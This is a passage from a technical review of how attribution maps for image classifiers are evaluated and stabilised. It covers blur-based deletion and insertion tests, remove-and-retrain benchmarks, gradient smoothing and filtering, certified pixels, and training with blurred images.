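*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests that work with any attribution map. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. If the probability falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0 over the whole test, the area is 0.45, and if the same fall happens over the first tenth of the pixels, the area is 0.045. The insertion test starts from an image without the evidence and restores pixels in the same order. For this test, a larger area is better.

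Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image. On a plain canvas, the outline of the restored region can itself suggest a class, as when an oval patch may look like a balloon. Restoring sharp pixels to a blurred copy creates weaker outlines, and it gave higher scores for every method.

For deletion they use a constant grey, because blurring a small region does little when a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and the remaining coarse information. They say they want to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, but a grey patch may do that partly by adding new edges.

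A blurred image is a fair starting point only if the classifier can't recognise the object in it. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, note that earlier studies used blur widths of σ = 3 or σ = 5, which can leave the class with a probability far above zero. They chose σ = 10 and report that this reduced the probability to about zero. But Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found an average probability of 0.32 after blurring entire photographs with the same nominal σ. Both groups used a ResNet-50 and photographs of similar size, though Agarwal and Nguyen used only photographs that the network classified correctly.

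The starting probability therefore needs checking for each photograph. Fong and Vedaldi rescale their results so that the fully blurred photograph counts as zero. This corrects for a nonzero starting probability, but a test still can't measure the importance of evidence that the blur leaves in place.

### Why blur treats maps unequally

Maps made from pixel gradients tend to rank scattered pixels highest, while Grad-CAM ranks whole regions highest. Blurring scattered pixels removes little evidence. In a smooth part of a photograph, a pixel is already close to the average of its neighbours, so blurring hardly changes it. A pixel near an edge changes more, but its sharp neighbours still show where the edge is. Blurring a whole region removes the edges inside it, because no sharp neighbours remain to show where they were.

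The edge detector from earlier sections scores 0.85 on the sharp row, which has a step between pixels 4 and 5. To illustrate the difference, the table gives the detector's score after replacing some pixels with their values from a copy blurred at σ = 3, or with black.

| Pixels replaced | Blurred values | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.91 | 1.70 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 0.85 |

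Replacing four scattered pixels with blurred values raises the score slightly, because grey pixels among black and white ones create small rises in brightness. Replacing four adjacent pixels removes almost two thirds of the score, and replacing eight removes all of it. Filling with black never lowers the score, because it only moves the edge to the border of the patch or adds a second edge.

A deletion test with blur could therefore score a pixel-gradient map poorly just because of its shape, even if every pixel it marked was important. The same applies to insertion, because scattered sharp pixels on a blurred canvas look like specks, while a restored region looks like part of an object.

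Some of Bansal and colleagues' results fit this argument, although their insertion test started from a blank image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's average deletion score was 0.23, about the same as for methods that mark regions (0.18 for LIME, 0.21 for the blur masks and 0.26 for a sliding grey patch). But its average insertion score was only 0.20, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for those methods. The methods differ in more than shape, however, so the gap could have other causes.

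One possible control is to repeat the test with each map flipped left to right. The flipped map has the same texture but marks different places, so the difference between the two results better reflects the choice of pixels.

### Experiments on the shape of the map

More direct tests of the shape argument use ROAR (remove and retrain), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR removes the pixels ranked highest by an attribution map from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. The map scores better if accuracy drops more. Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the network, but the measured accuracy is that of a new network, which may use evidence that the original one ignored.

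In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR with two pixel-removal methods that use no information about the network. One removes random individual pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
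| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The new network still recognised most of the birds with nine tenths of the pixels removed at random. The rectangle is a far better "explanation" than the random selection by ROAR's standard, although neither contains any information about what the original network used.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps with a Gaussian filter before running the test. In the paper's 2026 version, smoothing improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, though some differences were small. Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

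They point out that a filter applied to a finished map can't add information about the network, so a better result doesn't prove that the map is more informative. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. But a filter can make existing information easier to use. If averaging a speckled map shows more clearly which region mattered, some of the improvement is legitimate. The random rectangles are stronger evidence for the effect of shape, because this explanation doesn't apply to them.

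*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Its own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse in ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps, but about as well after smoothing. For IG and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

Scattered pixels may be only part of the reason for those two poor results. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing which CIFAR-10 pixels a method had selected. With masks from a version of IG combined with SmoothGrad, the network's accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. When a fixed colour fills the removed pixels, a retrained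 network can infer the class from the pattern they form. A map that traces the object well can therefore keep accuracy high, which worsens its ROAR score.

All these experiments used constant or interpolated fills, so they test the shape argument only indirectly. A blurred pixel usually stays closer to its original value than one replaced with grey, which should make scattered deletions even weaker. But blurred regions also keep more of their content than grey ones, so the size of the bias under blur is unknown.

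### Other replacements and the ranking of methods

Brunke and colleagues showed that changing the fill can reverse which attribution method does better. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from photographs of flamingos one at a time, using maps from RISE and Grad-CAM. RISE did better with a blurred fill at σ = 10, and Grad-CAM did better with a constant colour. Grad-CAM also did better with the blurred fill when they removed the least important pixels first. Both methods produce smooth maps, so the difference between scattered pixels and regions can't easily explain the reversal. These results are for individual photographs, so they don't show how often the ranking of the methods changes or whether it would also change in an average over many photographs.

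Rong and colleagues use a fill closely related to blur. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. If a whole region is missing, they solve the equations for all its pixels together, so that colours spread inwards from the border. Blurring a goldfish leaves an orange smear, whereas this interpolation uses none of the goldfish's own pixels.

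They ranked eight variants of IG and Guided Backpropagation on CIFAR-10, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rankings from the two orders of removal were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With interpolation, the correlation was 0.61. In a comparison of four IG variants, the one with SmoothGrad came last under one order and first under the other when a fixed colour was used, but first under both with interpolation. ROAD (remove and debias), the interpolated test without retraining, avoids much of the leak through the mask, but smoothing still affects its results. Song and colleagues' Gaussian filter improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

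Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence different fills leave behind. They cut the birds out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes in four ways, and tested whether Inception v3 could still identify the birds. One of the fills was inpainting, in which a generative network creates a plausible background.

| Fill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
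| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur left the most evidence, presumably because the bird's colours and rough shape remained. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but that doesn't show it removes the bird most cleanly, because noise can push the network towards other classes, and a network could correctly guess some birds from the background alone.

Agarwal and Nguyen also replaced the usual fills with inpainting in three methods that make maps: LIME, a sliding patch, and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's blur masks. On ImageNet, the blur masks' deletion score improved from 0.153 to 0.131. The other two methods also improved, and the ranking stayed the same, with LIME first and the sliding patch last. Inpainting did not change the ranking on a dataset of scenes either. The fill therefore affects scores more reliably than rankings, at least when only the fill used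 to make the maps changes and the test stays fixed.

### Blurring tests for maps of uncertainty

Some attribution maps explain a network's uncertainty about an image rather than a single class score. To test such a map, researchers blur the pixels it ranks highest and check whether the uncertainty falls. But blurring also creates uncertainty, as seen in the rising entropy of VGG-16's class probabilities.

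Blurring a confusing region can therefore both lower and raise the entropy, and the net change depends on the blur width σ. Suppose that hiding a distracting second object lowers the entropy by 0.8, while the blur itself adds 0.2 at one width and 1.0 at a larger one. The entropy then falls by 0.6 at the first width and rises by 0.2 at the second, so the same map would pass the test at one and fail at the other. It could also fail at a very small width, because the distracting object would still be recognisable. Such tests need results for several blur widths, and for random regions of the same size and shape.

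### Unfamiliar images

With any kind of fill, the score may drop because the picture looks odd rather than because evidence is missing, since the classifier was trained on whole photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen report that about a fifth of 100,000 images that LIME had partly greyed out received one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). They also describe a photograph of a freight car in which greying out part of the car lowered the probability of the freight car label from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out the background instead, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003.

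Fong and Vedaldi respond by choosing changes that resemble natural imaging effects. A soft-edged blur introduces no hard border, and cameras often produce blurred areas. The examples above use grey segments, so they don't show that blur has the same problem. Still, a blurred bird on a sharp branch is unusual, and blurring can add support for a wrong class as well as remove support for the right one, as it did for the Persian cat.

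Rong and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to measure how much unfamiliar images distort a test. If they do distort it, retraining the network on them should change the ranking of attribution methods. When the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with a fixed colour, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15. With interpolated pixels the correlation was 0.84, so unfamiliarity mattered much less. They didn't run this comparison for blur, which also draws on neighbouring pixels but leaves more of the original evidence in place than interpolation does.

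Inpainting looks more natural than blur and removes more evidence, but it makes the result depend on a second network. When Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainting network to fill in everything around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the background.

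## Smoothing and training methods that steady the maps

Researchers have tried to steady attribution maps by averaging or filtering gradients, changing how a network is built or trained, and adding blurred images to its training data. They mostly tested the maps against noise or tiny adversarial changes, so their results give only indirect evidence about blurred photographs.

None of these methods can restore detail that a blur has removed. Two photographs that differ only in a faint pattern of stripes repeating every 4 pixels can become identical after a blur with σ = 2 and rounding to 256 brightness steps. The same network and method then give the same map for both, so no one can tell from the map which photograph had the stripes.

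A smoother map isn't necessarily more faithful, either. A blank map is perfectly smooth and never changes.

### Averaging gradients over noise

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average of input gradients equals the gradient of an averaged score:

average of ∇f(x + noise) = ∇(average of f(x + noise))

Researchers often call SmoothGrad's averaging Gaussian smoothing, but it differs from a Gaussian blur. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, while a blur averages neighbouring pixels within one image. The noise level is therefore measured in units of brightness, and the blur width is measured as a distance.

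In the earlier example, the score was half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The gradient of that score is a linear function of the pixels, so the noise averages out and SmoothGrad returns the clean gradient exactly. Blurring the row, by contrast, changed the gradient.

Ye proves bounds on what SmoothGrad gains and loses. Stability here has a special meaning: how little the map for a fixed photograph changes when one image in the training set changes. If U is the bound on that change for the plain input gradient, the bound for SmoothGrad is

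U × (C/s)^(1/(1 + βc))

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, C depends on the sizes of the network's weights, β measures how sharply the training loss curves, and c sets the size of the training steps. More noise lowers the bound, but not always in proportion. If βc is 1, doubling the noise lowers it by 29%, not by half.

The cost is a loss of fidelity, which in this analysis means closeness to the plain input gradient. The expected distance between the two maps is at most

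Λ s √m

where m is the number of pixel values and Λ again depends on the weights. The square root appears because noise of size s on every value moves the whole image by about s√m. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √m is 388, so noise at 15% of the brightness range moves the image by about 58. SmoothGrad therefore describes the network's behaviour over a wide region around the photograph.

This second bound can hold only for networks with smooth activations. The gradient is 1 just above a ReLU's threshold, but about half of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, so the average gradient is about ½ even when the noise is tiny.

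To test the trade-off, Ye trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. The table also includes pairs of networks with different designs, including Swin-T, a vision transformer. Each smoothed map is an average over 100 copies of the image with added noise of 15% of the pixel range. The overlap is between the 500 highest-scoring pixels of each map.

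| Networks and method | Structural similarity, plain | With noise averaging | Top-500 overlap, plain | With noise averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, input gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, IG | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Two ResNet-50s, Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T, input gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
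| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, IG | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

For the two ResNet-50s, an overlap of 0.061 means that the lists of 500 pixels share about 57. SmoothGrad's averaging raises this to about 109, compared with about 5 expected by chance, but most of the top pixels still depend on which photographs the network was trained on. A blur experiment could also use these figures as its retraining control, with 0.16 as the baseline structural similarity for input gradients.

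The distance between two maps, the study's main measure of stability, fell steadily as the noise increased. This may be partly because the maps shrank, since derivatives that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The distance from the plain gradient rose steadily. By the study's definition this is a loss of fidelity, but it is not necessarily a loss of faithfulness, because the plain gradient of a saturated detector is zero and an average that differs from it may be a better explanation. The tests varied the training data, the training recipe and the network design, but not the sharpness of the photographs.

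### Certified pixels

Noisy copies can also provide a guarantee. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) make an attribution map for each of 100 noisy copies and mark the top K% of pixels in each map. They label a pixel important if it is almost certainly in the top group in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, and unimportant if it is almost certainly outside that group in more than 75% of them. They leave all other pixels unlabeled.

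The guarantee is that no sufficiently small change to the photograph can alter a certified label. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and the limit is

R = s × Φ⁻¹(0.75)

where s is the noise level and Φ⁻¹(0.75), which is about 0.67, is the value that a standard normal variable stays below three quarters of the time. With s = 0.15, the limit is 0.10. The guarantee covers the labels produced by this vote, not the original map.

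A visible blur far exceeds that limit. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a blur with σ = 1 changes one row across a black-and-white edge by 0.43. An edge 100 rows tall changes by 4.3, and covering that at the same 75% threshold would take noise more than six times the brightness range. Anani and colleagues didn't test blur, and their certificates don't cover it.

They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. On ResNet-18, the pixel-level maps from the input gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation had almost no certified pixels. RISE had the most, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network under rules that conserve its total.

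Stability alone doesn't make a map useful. When Anani and colleagues computed the gradient and Guided Backpropagation at the last layer instead of at the pixels, both methods had very high certification rates, but their maps were nearly constant grids. In composites of four photographs, the maps did no better than chance at marking the photograph that contained the class.

### Filtering the gradient

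Instead of averaging over many images, a program can remove the high spatial frequencies from a single gradient. If it uses a Gaussian blur B, each value in the filtered map Bᵀg(x) is exactly the derivative of the score with respect to the strength of a soft spot of brightness centred on that pixel, rather than the brightness of the pixel alone. This map differs from Bᵀg(Bx) because it uses the gradient at the sharp photograph x, not at the blurred photograph Bx.

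FORGrad, the method introduced in *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), filters out every frequency above a cut-off chosen separately for each network and attribution method. It tries a range of cut-offs on 1,280 photographs and keeps the one with the best faithfulness score, defined as the insertion result minus the deletion result. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on other photographs. The last two columns show how much random noise in the input changes a map, so lower is better.

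| | Faithfulness score, plain | Filtered | Change under noise, plain | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| IG | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Filtered SmoothGrad scored close to RISE's 0.41 and took 48 seconds for 100 images, while RISE took 626. Filtering the plain gradient added about a tenth of a second per 100 images.

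The faithfulness gains are hard to interpret because the cut-off was chosen using the same measure. Testing on new photographs prevents overfitting to particular images but not to the measure, and the previous section showed that smoothing can improve a map's result in removal tests through the map's shape alone. Muzellec and colleagues checked for a bias towards smooth maps by scoring random ones. Soft blobs scored −0.018 and scattered pixels 0.041, so the measure doesn't automatically reward smoothness. But the blobs were in random places, so this control can't show whether smoothness helps a map that already marks roughly the right area. On a second measure, which correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, filtering made almost no difference. That measure tends to favour maps with fine detail, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

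They also argue that the discarded frequencies are mostly noise, because a filtered gradient predicted how the score responds to changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did. That result depends on which changes are tested. If a linear classifier gives alternate pixels weights of +1 and −1, its score depends entirely on fine stripes, and a filter that removes those stripes from the gradient leaves a blank map.

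This matters for blur because the first-order estimate of how a blur changes the score is g(x)·(Bx − x), and the vector Bx − x consists mainly of fine detail. If the filter keeps only patterns too coarse for the blur to affect, the filtered gradient predicts almost no change, however much the score drops. A filtered map can therefore fail to show the dependence on fine detail that makes a classifier vulnerable to blur. Muzellec and colleagues tested stability on noisy inputs, not on blurred ones.

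### How pooling and striding roughen the gradient

The same study helps explain where much of the speckle comes from. In a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer during backpropagation, and a checkerboard pattern appeared. Untrained networks showed similar jumps, which suggests that they come from the architecture rather than from anything the networks learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made the jumps much smaller.

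For example, suppose a row of pixels is pooled in windows of two, and a gradient of 1 returns to each window. Max-pooling passes the whole gradient to the larger value in each window, giving a pattern such as 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Average pooling splits it equally, giving ½ at every position.

Striding, which means moving a filter or window more than one position at a time, has a similar effect. If a filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 moves two positions at a time, alternate input positions fall under one and two placements of the filter. Backpropagation then turns a uniform gradient into 1, 2, 1, 2. Muzellec and colleagues found that max-pooling with a stride of 1 introduced less high-frequency content in VGG-16 than strides of 2 or 4, which introduced about the same amount as each other.

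Anti-aliased pooling addresses this part of the problem. It takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then drops every second value. With the blur weights ¼, ½, ¼, the middle weight equals the sum of the outer two, so a uniform gradient stays uniform when propagated back, and the alternation disappears. The maximum still passes its whole gradient to one position, so some speckle should remain. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and none of the studies discussed here measured what anti-aliased pooling does to attribution maps, for sharp or blurred inputs.

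### Adversarial training and smoothed feature maps

Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead of its gradients. At each step, the program searches for a tiny pixel change that makes the network's error as large as possible, and then trains the network on the altered image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines this with a block that smooths the feature maps. If A is a feature map and G a small blur, the block outputs

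A + mix(GA)

where "mix" is a learned combination of the blurred feature maps at each position. The unblurred A also passes through, so fine detail can still reach later layers, and the gradient can still return by that route without any smoothing.

The study compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The table gives results for the input gradient on two of these datasets. Sparsity is a Gini index, which approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the attribution. Output instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the raw scores, taking the largest value among nearby images with the same prediction.

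| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial + smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette, output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

When Gaussian noise changed the input without changing the prediction, structural similarity between the maps before and after the noise was lowest with ordinary training, higher with adversarial training, and highest with the smoothing block. Sparser maps may have an advantage, since mostly flat maps score higher on this measure.

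Adversarial training increased output instability, by contrast, and the smoothing block reversed only part of the increase. With the block, output instability was still higher than under ordinary training in all six combinations of dataset and method, although the gap was sometimes tiny. This isn't clear evidence that the maps became less stable, because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its scores steady, which makes the ratio larger even if the map moves no more than before.

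The smoothing block's own contribution is uncertain. The formula for its blur width gives a σ of about 4.6 for Fashion-MNIST's 28-pixel images, but the blur covers only 3 × 3 positions. The corner weights are therefore about 95% of the central one, which makes this "Gaussian" filter almost a plain average. The study also tested a plain average of the same size. On ImageNette, the input gradient's output instability was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the plain average. The difference between these nearly identical filters is more than twice the improvement from the Gaussian block, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from chance variation between training runs.

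Results on ROAD, the pixel-removal test with interpolated fills, were mixed. Adding the smoothing block to adversarial training raised the input gradient's score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19 but lowered IG's score on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28.

In a separate study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated input-gradient maps from 1 to 5. On whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, ordinary networks averaged 2.08, adversarially trained ones 2.99, and those with smoothing 3.33. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand.

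The trust ratings are encouraging, but they also call for caution. On the two datasets in this part of the study, the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary test images as the network people trusted least. Some participants praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, but a map can do that without showing what the network used to make its prediction.

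Mehrpanah and colleagues propose training with a larger learning rate to steady gradients with less computation. Large steps tend to carry a network out of sharply curved regions of the training loss, and under idealised assumptions they prove that this also limits how sharply the output curves as the pixels change. On a ResNet-50, the method took about a quarter as much computation as penalising curvature directly, though direct penalties gave the highest accuracy. The benefit didn't reliably extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights.

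Both studies tested stability with noise or adversarial changes, not blur. A blur usually changes the photograph much more than these do, so a map that stays steady under small changes may still shift when the photograph is blurred.

### Blurred images in the training data

Training on blurred images targets the problem more directly. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, proposed that convolutional networks depend too much on high spatial frequencies because their training images are nearly all sharp. They found that networks trained on a mixture of clear and blurry images predicted the brain's responses to objects better than standard networks did, were more sensitive to shape, and coped better with several kinds of visual noise.

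One version was trained with substantial blur. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025), which reused their VGG-16, gives the training widths as σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, chosen with equal probability. At σ = 8, patterns that repeat at intervals shorter than about 42 pixels lose more than half their contrast.

*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) also found that blur training improved recognition from coarse patterns in every convolutional network tested. Mixing sharp and blurred images throughout training made the networks tolerate the widest range of blur, while training on blurred images before switching to sharp ones helped little. Recognition of global shape improved only slightly or not at all. The two studies disagree about shape, but they may not be measuring the same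 thing, since "shape" can mean a preference for outlines when texture conflicts with them or the ability to combine distant parts into a whole. *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* presents the link between everyday blur and a reliance on global shape as a conjecture.

These experiments did test networks on blurred inputs, but the results above concern recognition and internal responses, not how far attribution maps move. One doesn't follow from the other. For any network, the change in a score under blur is

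f(Bx) − f(x) = ḡ·(Bx − x)

where ḡ is the average input gradient along the straight line from the sharp photograph to the blurred one. If training makes the two scores equal, the sum on the right must be zero. That is a single condition on the 150,528 derivatives of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, and it leaves the map a great deal of freedom. The edge detector without a threshold met it perfectly, yet its gradient still moved.

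This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on blurred photographs improved classification but did little for Grad-CAM maps, which improved only when Debiased-CAM added the map to the training objective. Blur training may help pixel gradients even less, because they also pass through the early gates, which remained unsteady after such training in Vasiljevic and colleagues' VGG-16.
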